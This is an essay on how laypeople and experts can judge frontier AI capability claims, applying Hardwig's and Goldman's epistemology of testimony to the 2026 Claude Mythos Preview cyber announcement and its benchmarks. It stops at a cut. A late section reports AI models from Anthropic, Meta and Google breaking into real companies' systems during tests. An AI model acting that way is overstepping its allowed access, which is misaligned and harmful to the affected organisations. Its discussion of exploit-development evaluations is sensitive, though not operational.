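# Who is positioned to evaluate frontier AI capability claims, and on what grounds

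## What a capability claim is, who judges it, and why outsiders depend on testimony

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a particular task under stated conditions, at a stated success rate or cost. Companies that build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems of their day, make such claims with every release, and very few of the people who hear them can check them. An unusually important example came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to a group of large technology and security firms and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical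 software. Commentators soon gave the reason more bluntly than Anthropic had, saying that the model was too dangerous to release.

Informed people disagreed about whether to believe this. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restricted release in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security with 25 years in the industry, was sceptical in an interview with Fortune (2026), though he allowed that the model might help find a great many problems. According to Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), AI that searches for vulnerabilities was not new, and the harder problem was what to do after finding them. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*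 that readers should discount the companies' own claims almost entirely, at least at first. Graham Barlow (2026) reported in *Releasing a model this capable comes with risks* that by June Anthropic had released a public version, called Fable 5, with extensive safety controls.

A policymaker, journalist or citizen following this in April could not run the model. They had to work out exactly what people were claiming and then decide whom to believe.

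### The parts of a capability claim

Much of the public heard something like "the model can hack". There is little point in arguing over that claim until somebody specifies the task, the conditions, the success rate, the cost and the system.

"Hacking" covers several tasks. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack, which many weaknesses never allow. Using a working attack to take control of a company's whole network is another task. A model can be strong at one of these and weak at another. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie (2026), cites a figure for exploit development specifically: Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, where Anthropic's previous flagship model had produced two.

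The strength of a capability claim also depends on its conditions, such as the kind of software tested and the amount of human help. Schneier and Lie expect language models to do best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and widely used open-source projects, and worst on industrial control systems, medical device firmware or a regional bank's software. If they are right, success against a browser is weak evidence about a hospital's equipment. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview found nearly all of its vulnerabilities without human steering, which is a much stronger claim than that an expert found them with the model's help.

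Calculating a success rate requires counting failures. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that human experts would need around 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It is fair to say either that the model can take over the network or that it does so three times in ten, but the two descriptions leave rather different impressions. For vulnerability discovery, the count of failures has to include false alarms. Schneier complained that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel" without disclosing how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. If it did so thousands of times, skilled people would still have to separate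 the real flaws from the false alarms.

A claim that a model can do a task may hold at one budget and fail at a tenth of it. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) repeats Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better in the institute's tests when the testers used more tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text by which developers meter and bill the use of a model, so using more of them costs more.

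A capability claim also has to specify the version of the model, because a model can change while its name stays the same. In May 2026 the institute tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. Kumail Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per version, chance alone could explain the difference between 6 of 10 and the earlier version's 3 of 10 on the first simulation, but it is a less convincing explanation for the result on the second.

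With the parts filled in, the claim might be that the version of Claude Mythos Preview the institute tested in April 2026 took over one simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, within the testers' token budget. A person can believe this and still doubt that the model could take over a bank's network.

### Who judges, and with what

Five groups did most of the arguing over Mythos Preview, and the same five turn up in most disputes of this kind.

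The developer, meaning the company that built the model, including its staff, has the model, the logs of its failures and the history of its training. But it also has a product to sell, and its engineers know some kinds of software much better than others. AI practitioners, who build frontier models or work with them daily, have an intuitive sense of how such systems behave and how fast they improve, but many have never defended a network. Security professionals, who find, exploit or fix weaknesses in software and networks, know how hard it is to turn a flaw into actual damage, but in April most of them had no access to the model. Access here means whatever someone judging a claim has been able to see or run.

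Outside evaluators are bodies other than the developer that run their own tests on models. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that the AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview and had given models the same tests of cyber skill since 2023, so it could compare this model directly with its predecessors. But these evaluators depend on developers for early access, and they measure only performance on the tests they have built. Academic critics, researchers who dispute capability claims in public, usually have no stake in the product and have some practice in spotting weak inference. They tend to work from published evidence alone, so whatever the developer left out is missing from their analysis too.

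These people argue largely over three kinds of material, including benchmarks and system cards. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets anyone compare models' scores. Anthropic cited the CyberGym benchmark to show the gap between Mythos Preview and its next-best model. A system card is a document in which the developer describes a new model's capabilities, its safety properties and the tests behind those descriptions. It can be long and technical, but it is still the developer's account of its own product.

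Capture-the-flag tests come from the training and competitions of human hackers. The organiser hides a "flag", typically a short string of text, inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and the contestant has to find and exploit the weakness to retrieve it. An attempt succeeds only if the contestant produces the string. BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks, a level at which no model had solved anything before April 2025. Each task isolates one skill, while a real attack strings together dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute also built a 32-step simulation. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up" over earlier ones in a field that was already moving quickly.

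### Hardwig on epistemic dependence

Almost everyone learns all of this through testimony, the philosophers' word for being told that something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that a speaker can lie, make a mistake or express himself badly. A hearer who has only the speaker's word seems to have no protection against any of these, so testimony looks like a poor foundation for belief. Intermediaries do not necessarily help. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) observes that reporters often pass on claims they cannot verify themselves.

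In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that beliefs resting on such testimony can be rational. Suppose A is an expert who has evidence for a proposition p, and B is a layperson who has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, for instance because B knows that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argued that this is enough to make B's belief in p rational.

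He was careful not to overstate this odd sort of reason. B's discovery that A has evidence for p does not strengthen the case for p. A chain of people relying on one another also has to end with someone who holds the evidence directly. Applied to April 2026, this means that a hundred articles repeating Anthropic's vulnerability count all depend on the same source.

Hardwig listed four ways in which a layperson can fall short of an expert. The layperson has not done the inquiry; could not do it, perhaps not even with training; cannot assess the merits of the expert's evidence; and may not understand that evidence at all. A legislator reading about a flaw in an operating system's kernel will often fall short in all four. Hardwig held that the layperson should usually defer where expert opinion exists, because a person who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and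 less tested beliefs. This advice runs against a common ideal of the rational person, which he finds in Descartes's methodological doubt and sees summed up in Kant's maxim to think for oneself. The layperson may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge them. Asking a second expert about the first does not restore independence, because the layperson then depends on the second expert too.

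Experts depend on testimony too. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, reporting an experiment that isolated 47 events of interest from about 2.5 million photographs. No single author could have done the work, and many could not have explained how a given number in the paper was derived. Experts without access to a restricted AI model are in much the same position. A security professional with thirty years' experience who has never run Mythos Preview knows far more than the legislator about what a good exploit looks like, but still has to take someone's word for what this model produced.

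Hardwig described two cases in which a layperson need not simply defer to an expert, and both bear on disputes over AI. In the first, the layperson may rationally decline to defer on the ground that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. He noted that such charges matter more coming from a layperson, because an expert's peers can test the arguments directly and will catch a biased colleague anyway. In the second, experts disagree. Hardwig granted that the layperson then has no way to decide between them without some way of ranking them, and even the best experts may disagree. If ranking fails, the layperson has to suspend belief or choose an expert for reasons that are admittedly not rational.

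Philosophers often sum up this position by saying that laypeople's reliance on experts is blind. The word "blind" comes from a later paper, published in 1991, in which Hardwig first wrote that trust must be "at least partially blind" and then dropped the qualifier. If this reliance is blind, the reader of April's headlines could have done no better than pick a side.

*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* replies to Hardwig by disputing an earlier step in his argument. It rejects what it calls his "no-evidence thesis", that a person who believes something on testimony has no evidence for it. It argues that B's good reason for thinking that A has good reasons to believe p is itself evidence for p. Hardwig anticipated this objection and thought it depended on how one defines "evidence". For someone deciding what to believe about an AI model, the reply is more convincing. If a trustworthy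 tester's report makes a claim more probable, it serves as evidence for the claim, even though its force depends on tests the reader will never see.

### Goldman's reply: the novice and the two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman took up the case that Hardwig had found hardest. In this novice/two-expert problem, a novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and must decide which to trust more. The novice either has no opinions about the subject or has too little confidence in them to judge the experts by them. Unlike a scientist assessing a colleague, the novice cannot check the experts' statements against existing knowledge of the subject, and lacks the time or ability to become an expert before having to decide.

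Some philosophers hold that a hearer is entitled to believe what people say unless there is a reason against it. Goldman pointed out that this default doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, because it supports both equally. The hearer has to choose between them based on what he learns about the speakers. Goldman gives the example of someone who sits in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to a bystander describe the make and colour of passing cars. It seems reasonable to believe the bystander. Then the listener opens his eyes and sees that the bystander is wearing a blindfold. He is no longer justified in believing the descriptions, even though he has learned nothing new about the cars.

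On Goldman's account, Hardwig gave too little weight to the reasons a novice can have for thinking that one expert's grounds are better than another's. The novice lacks the experts' reasons for their conclusions but may still be able to compare the experts, much as a juror who did not see a crime can find out which witness was at the scene and which has poor eyesight. Goldman did not say that such reasons are always available or easy to find. He called his paper exploratory and concluded only that a novice's trust in experts need not be blind.

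Goldman defines the expert his novice is looking for in terms of truth. An expert in a domain holds more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people do. The expert must also possess a substantial body of truths, because someone could know more than a badly misinformed crowd and still know little. Finally, the expert must be able to use this knowledge to reach true answers to new questions. This last requirement matters a good deal for claims about frontier AI, since each new model raises questions that nobody has answered.

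Being an expert in this sense differs from being reputed to be one. Goldman's "reputational expert" is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts*, adds that reputation is neither necessary for expertise, since geniuses go unrecognised, nor sufficient, since charlatans can be famous. A novice sees reputations directly but has to infer expertise.

Grundmann also thinks that defining experts by their true beliefs includes the wrong people. Suppose Max knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend, a world-famous mathematician, who instantly and correctly answers anything he asks. Max can form true beliefs about new mathematical questions, but he is plainly not a mathematician. Grundmann instead defines experts by the evidence they possess and their skill in reasoning from it. This definition suits frontier AI, where a commentator with good contacts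 inside a developer may be right about its models again and again. Such a commentator deserves to be believed because of that record, but is relaying someone else's judgment and will be wrong when the contacts are wrong.

Goldman then listed five places where a novice might look for evidence about rival experts:

1. the arguments each expert gives in support of their own view and against the other's
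2. agreement from other experts on one side or the other
3. appraisals of the two by people in a position to judge expertise, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

The list has also been used outside philosophy. In *Expertise and public policy*, Matthew Thomas and Buckmaster (2013) turned much of it into questions for Australian parliamentarians, reasoning that people who cannot judge a claim themselves can still judge whom to believe.

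### How far a report should move a belief

Finding that a developer has an interest, or that an evaluator has a good record, does not yet tell a reader how much to change their mind. For that there is a simple piece of arithmetic, which Goldman himself uses to work out when a second expert's agreement counts for anything. Write H for a capability claim and E for a piece of evidence, such as somebody's report that the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

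likelihood ratio = P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H)

The rule for revising a belief is then a multiplication:

odds on H after the evidence = odds on H before it × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way of writing probabilities. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in favour for every four against, which is a probability of 20 per cent.

Suppose a reader puts the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent, that a new model can complete a certain simulated attack at least three times in ten. The developer then announces that it can. The reader guesses that the developer would say so 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true, and 30 per cent of the time if it were false, because of a lucky run, a lenient test or salesmanship. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3. Multiplying the original odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent.

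Suppose instead that the same news had come from an outside evaluator that publishes its results whatever they are. The reader again puts the chance of hearing it at 90 per cent if the claim is true, but at only 5 per cent if it is false. The ratio is now 18, so the odds become 18 to 4 and the probability is about 82 per cent. The figures are invented, but the lesson does not depend on them. Both reports have the same content and are equally likely if the claim is true, but the evaluator's report is stronger evidence because the reader would be less likely to hear it if the claim were false.

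A report that the speaker would have made whatever the facts has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds that the claim is true. Newport's advice to discount the companies' statements almost entirely amounts to giving them a ratio close to 1. That is a reason to ignore an announcement, but people easily mistake it for a reason to think the announcement false. Evidence counts against the claim only if its ratio is below 1, meaning that it was more likely to turn up if the model could not do the task. A failed attempt by a competent tester with full access would count against the claim, but a company's eagerness to sell its product would not.

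## Splitting an announcement into separate claims: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026 made four claims about Claude Mythos Preview, and commentators soon added another. Together they come to this:

1. The model finds unknown vulnerabilities in important software.
2. It turns vulnerabilities into working attacks.
3. It is much better at these things than earlier models.
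4. It can attack real networks that somebody is defending.
5. The consequences could be severe.

Anthropic described "a leap in these cyber skills" and warned of severe consequences once such capabilities spread to less careful actors, but it did not say that the model could break into a well-defended network. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman came close to saying so when he predicted, in a passage Newport quotes, that wide availability would let every criminal or terrorist group hack any major infrastructure system.

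Two claims are worth separating whenever one could be true and the other false, because each then needs its own evidence. For example, a model could write excellent attacks but be no better at it than last year's model.

Separating the claims also explains how people can agree about most of the facts but disagree sharply about the consequences. Suppose two specialists both think a model has a 95 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in a bank's systems and, if it finds one, an 80 per cent chance of writing a working attack. They disagree only about the chance that the attack would get past the bank's defenders, which one puts at 30 per cent and the other at 90. Multiplying the three figures gives 23 per cent for the first specialist and 68 per cent for the second. The first will call the announcement overblown and the second will call it alarming, and a longer list of bugs found by the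 model would hardly bring them closer. The numbers are invented, but much of the dispute over Mythos Preview followed this pattern.

### Finding flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for security vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and prompted the model to find a vulnerability. They had each copy of the model focus on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check suspected bugs and wrote a report. Another copy then assessed whether the bug was real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The worst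 was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely.

Individual finds like this one are good evidence, because the software's maintainers have acknowledged and fixed them. The count of thousands is less well supported. When the post appeared, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases and coming within one level in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues reached "thousands" of high-severity flaws by assuming that the contractors would agree with the remaining ratings at the same rate, which they admitted was uncertain. The announcement gave the figure without this caveat. Anthropic was also sending its most serious findings to the contractors first, so the 198 were probably not representative of the rest.

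Companies that tried the model on their own software mostly confirmed that it finds real flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, collects their reports. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Amazon Web Services found it better than earlier models and useful even on some of its best-tested code. The infrastructure company Cloudflare reported few false alarms. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, said that less than three weeks of work with frontier models had matched a year of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), but this result covered several models together, including OpenAI's.

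None of this establishes how much better the model was than its predecessors at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. In a later effort using Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs. But according to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*, Mozilla had also become much better at running models at scale, so the new model was not the only cause of the increase.

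The same problem affects the most striking statistic in Epoch AI's review. The number of publicly recorded high-severity and critical vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. A much better model could explain the increase, but so could more searching. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and OpenAI was funding a programme of its own, so the count might have risen sharply even if everyone had used an older model. A fair test would give the new model and an older one the same code and the same budget. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark that measured the discovery of vulnerabilities in source code and was still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

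One project, curl, could compare the model with other AI tools that had already been used on its code. curl is a free tool for transferring data, with about thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Anthropic's offer of access had stalled, and that someone else who had the model eventually ran it on curl's code and sent him a report. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that the documentation already described, and the other was an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counts the bug as a false alarm too.) The report also described about twenty other bugs, clearly and with hardly any mistakes. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, including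 fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools, though he allowed that those tools had the easier bugs to find and that the model might do better on other code. Epoch AI inferred that older AI had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have found. Later events suggest instead that the model's scan in May missed many bugs that were still there. In June the project fixed 18 vulnerabilities in a single release. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, reported that the security start-up AISLE had found six of them. One of the 18 had been in curl for 25 years, so it was presumably there during the scan. The miss may reflect the effort put into the scan as much as the model's ability, since somebody ran it only once, on a project they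 did not know well.

AISLE also produced the sceptics' favourite evidence. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small, cheap models that anyone can download on the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, and the models "recovered much of the same analysis". Newport reported that all eight models had found the flaw Anthropic had publicised in the FreeBSD operating system. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that only one model found the OpenBSD flaw, a result that is quoted less often.

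AISLE gave the models the vulnerable function itself, so they did not have to search for these flaws. It often added a hint, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when a number grows too large and wraps around. As a reader pointed out under Newport's article, AISLE itself called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. People who quoted the results tended to leave out this qualification. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that Schneier, Marcus and Newport were among those who cited the test, and that Newport counted it twice, once under Fort's name and once as a finding by the head of the AI company Hugging Face, who had only been describing Fort's experiment.

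AISLE later ran a better experiment. In *System Over Model*, Fort acknowledged that the first test had given the models the right code snippet and leading context. He then built a simple scanner and ran cheap models over the whole FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, the core code of the two operating systems. The models found real bugs without being shown where to look. In *“Mythos” at Home, and It’s Called AISLE*, Fort claimed that AISLE and Anthropic had each been credited with three published FreeBSD vulnerabilities in the same release cycle. AISLE sells this kind of analysis, and equal counts don't necessarily mean equally serious flaws. Still, searching a whole codebase is the right kind of evidence for a claim about discovery, and the results support the sceptics. Mythos Preview clearly finds vulnerabilities, but other systems were finding them too.

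### Turning flaws into attacks

The evidence on exploit development looks quite different. Carlini and colleagues ran the experiment behind the figures Schneier and Lie cited, 181 successful Firefox attacks for Mythos Preview and two for Opus 4.6. The experiment used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and Mozilla had since patched, in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 needed several hundred attempts for its two successes.

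According to a footnote, the target was a test program that imitated part of Firefox. It lacked the browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the browser, and its other layers of protection. Newport cited the security researcher Philo Groves, who had objected that the attack needed common defences switched off and built on flaws that Opus had already found. Both points are correct. The missing defences limit what we can infer from the 181 exploits about attacks on a real user's browser. Using known flaws does not weaken the experiment as a test of exploit development, because it gives both models the same starting material, but it does mean that the experiment is not evidence about their ability to discover flaws.

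Two harder benchmarks appeared within weeks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch, and a program checks how far its attack gets through 16 ranked capabilities. The highest is arbitrary code execution, meaning that the attacker can run any code they like inside the V8 process. Mythos Preview reached it on 21 of the 41 flaws, with V8's standard protections switched on. No other model reached it in the same set-up, although one did so on 2 flaws with a proprietary set of supporting tools. In one case Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

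ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. With two hours for each task and the main protections off, Mythos Preview produced a working attack through the intended flaw on 157 tasks, about one in six, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow such an attack. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks. It gave its ExploitBench results and transcripts to that benchmark's creators, who verified them.

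The failures that Carlini and colleagues reported are just as informative. Mythos Preview found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because the kernel's layers of defence prevented it. It did better when starting from an ordinary account on a Linux machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it chained two to four flaws together to take complete control of the machine. It also fully exploited a remote flaw in FreeBSD, where the usual protections did not apply to the vulnerable code.

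Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90 per cent interval was 3 to 13 months ahead.

### Which Mythos Preview?

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to match Mythos Preview on several tests, and GPT-5.5's release had led to no catastrophe. This became a popular argument that there had been no leap. Epoch AI found that some people making this argument were right about an early version of Mythos Preview, taken from partway through development, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April was much stronger.

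The version names are easy to confuse. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first results in April, but they came from the early version of Mythos Preview, while Epoch AI uses "April" for the later, stronger version. On the 32-step network attack, the early version averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* includes results for the stronger version, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, as the early Mythos Preview had.

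| Test | Version of Mythos Preview | Who ran it | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, first test | Early | The institute | No active defenders or defensive tools |
| AISI, retest | April | The institute | Undefended networks again |
| Firefox experiment | Not specified; before 7 April | Anthropic | No browser sandbox |
| ExploitBench | April | Anthropic; benchmark's creators verified | V8's standard protections on |
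| ExploitGym | April, by Epoch AI's classification | Anthropic | Main protections off |
| curl scan | Not specified; probably April | An unnamed person with access | None involved; the model searched source code |

Many of the older benchmarks were also close to saturated, meaning that the best models were already near the highest achievable score. Newport relied on one of these, CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6. He called this solid incremental progress, but one could equally say that the failure rate had roughly halved, from 33.4 to 16.9 per cent. Neither description shows much about how far the models differ in ability, because Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. About 5 per cent of its tasks are described too vaguely to solve reliably, and the instructions don't make clear whether a model must use the particular flaw it was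 given.

Whether Mythos Preview was a leap also depends on what it is compared with. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they take a human expert, and tracks the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat the faster trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

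Two models from different companies had pulled ahead of the trend at about the same time. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months that overlaps the one for Mythos Preview. It still judged Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits, and said the gap shows on the newer benchmarks. In finding flaws, it thought Mythos Preview's likely advantages were fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws matter. These could save defenders a lot of work even if the model found the same flaws.

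### Defended networks and severe consequences

The AI Security Institute's simulated company had no active defenders or defensive software. The model started with access to the network and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems under those conditions, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It was still planning tests with live monitoring and incident response. In the spring of 2026, there was therefore very little direct evidence for the claim about defended networks, and the model's failure to exploit Linux remotely was some evidence against it.

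The consequences could be severe even if the model cannot defeat a well-run bank, because plenty of organisations are poorly defended. That depends on who gets hold of such models and whether people repair their software first, and Anthropic's warning was mostly about this. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, after a transition that might be "tumultuous". In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models of this level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. A claim about consequences is a forecast about people as well as models, so no benchmark score can confirm it.

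The practitioners Reuters interviewed in May mostly talked about this last stage. Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but complained that the response went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would carry over to the field. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official now at the security firm Halcyon, pointed out that criminals already carry out ransomware attacks in under an hour, and that most threats do not rely on AI. An unnamed vulnerability researcher with early access said the hard part was checking and fixing flaws, but acknowledged that Mythos Preview found more flaws with weaker instructions, which lowers the skill an attacker needs.

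Anthony Grieco of Cisco, a partner in Anthropic's programme, valued the model's speed and its help in reducing false alarms, but said organisations needed computing power and a well-designed working environment to get the most from it. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street agreed that this was a barrier to entry but expected it to disappear quickly. The Reuters headline called the fears overstated, but nobody in the article denied that the model was good at finding flaws, and several people said it was an improvement.

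### Where the sceptics stood

The best-known sceptics also differed in which claims they rejected. Newport's article is mainly about discovery and the size of the leap. He showed that language models had been finding and exploiting flaws before Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic had credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 previously unknown flaws. That is a sound reply to anyone who thought the ability was new. But he also suggested that Mythos Preview might be better understood as Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. The Firefox results already counted against this, and he answered them mainly with Groves's two objections.

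Stenberg's evidence covered the discovery of vulnerabilities in one unusually well-tested program, which gave him good grounds for saying that the model had not done much for curl. His broader verdict, that the hype had been "primarily marketing", covered claims he had not tested, including all the claims about exploits. He acknowledged that he could speak only about what the model had found in his own project. He also wrote that all modern AI models were good at finding security flaws, and that a project that had never used them would probably find a huge number, so readers who took the curl story to mean that AI could not find vulnerabilities had misread it.

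Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, said in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that he had not used the model, and offered what he called a few bets. One was that it was probably not as bad as Anthropic said, a view for which he relied on Heidy Khlaaf, an expert in AI and cybersecurity. A friend in the field also told him that the test conditions and the role of human helpers were unclear. These doubts concern the size of the leap and how far it carries over to the real world. Marcus was closer to Anthropic on the consequences. He thought the model might wreak havoc even if it was unreliable outside areas such as coding, and he praised the company's restraint in not releasing it. His main conclusion, that governments should oversee such releases, did not depend on how good the model was.

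So Marcus could doubt the announcement and still fear the technology without contradicting himself, and Evans could accept the technical advance but reject the alarm. A journalist who sorted them into believers and sceptics would have left out most of what they said.

### What later months showed

Some evidence about real networks came by accident. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*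 (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These were real systems, not ones built for testing, which makes it hard to maintain that success was confined to the laboratory. The incidents are weaker evidence about Mythos Preview in particular, since at least one involved its successor, Mythos 5. Break-ins alone also don't show that a model could defeat a well-staffed security team. Evans was right in May that evidence of success in the field was missing, but some had arrived by September. The institute's narrower finding, that the model could attack weakly defended systems, needed no revision. Friedman's description of criminals able to hack any major infrastructure system still went far beyond what the tests or incidents had shown.

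curl, meanwhile, had become a record of what AI-assisted discovery does to the people who must deal with the results. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, wrote in late May that reports were arriving at more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, and that their quality was higher than ever. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. The volunteers and staff were so overloaded that the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July. The early user who had told Reuters that the trouble lay in checking and fixing was describing curl's summer fairly exactly.

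In October Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the coming release would fix a flaw rated high severity, the first in curl since 2023. He did not say who or what had found it, but he wrote that autumn that every report of recent months had involved AI to some extent. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities during the year. His judgement that Mythos Preview had added little to curl still looked reasonable, as did his and Newport's point that other models could find flaws too. Newport's suggestion that Anthropic had merely tuned an older model to a few tests looked much less plausible after results on two exploit benchmarks that were released after the model.

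On 5 November Anthropic sent curl another batch of findings, this time from a scanning service for open-source projects. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, believed the service did not officially state which model it used. The batch contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and following the advice in the last would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but classified far too many findings as vulnerabilities. The project had also recently become stricter about what it would accept as one. About 11 per cent of the findings were vulnerabilities, as claimed, while 91 per cent identified something to fix.

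## Finding the claims that can be checked without trusting the speaker

When Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, the maintainers checked them against the code, so they did not have to decide how far they trusted Anthropic. Some other claims about AI also come with the means of testing them, and for those the speaker's standing and motives matter much less.

When a claim comes with a test that anyone can run and that false claims almost never pass, passing is strong evidence for the claim, whoever makes it. A reader who can't run the test still has to trust someone's report of the result, but that person can be a stranger or a competitor of the speaker.

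### Machine-checked proof

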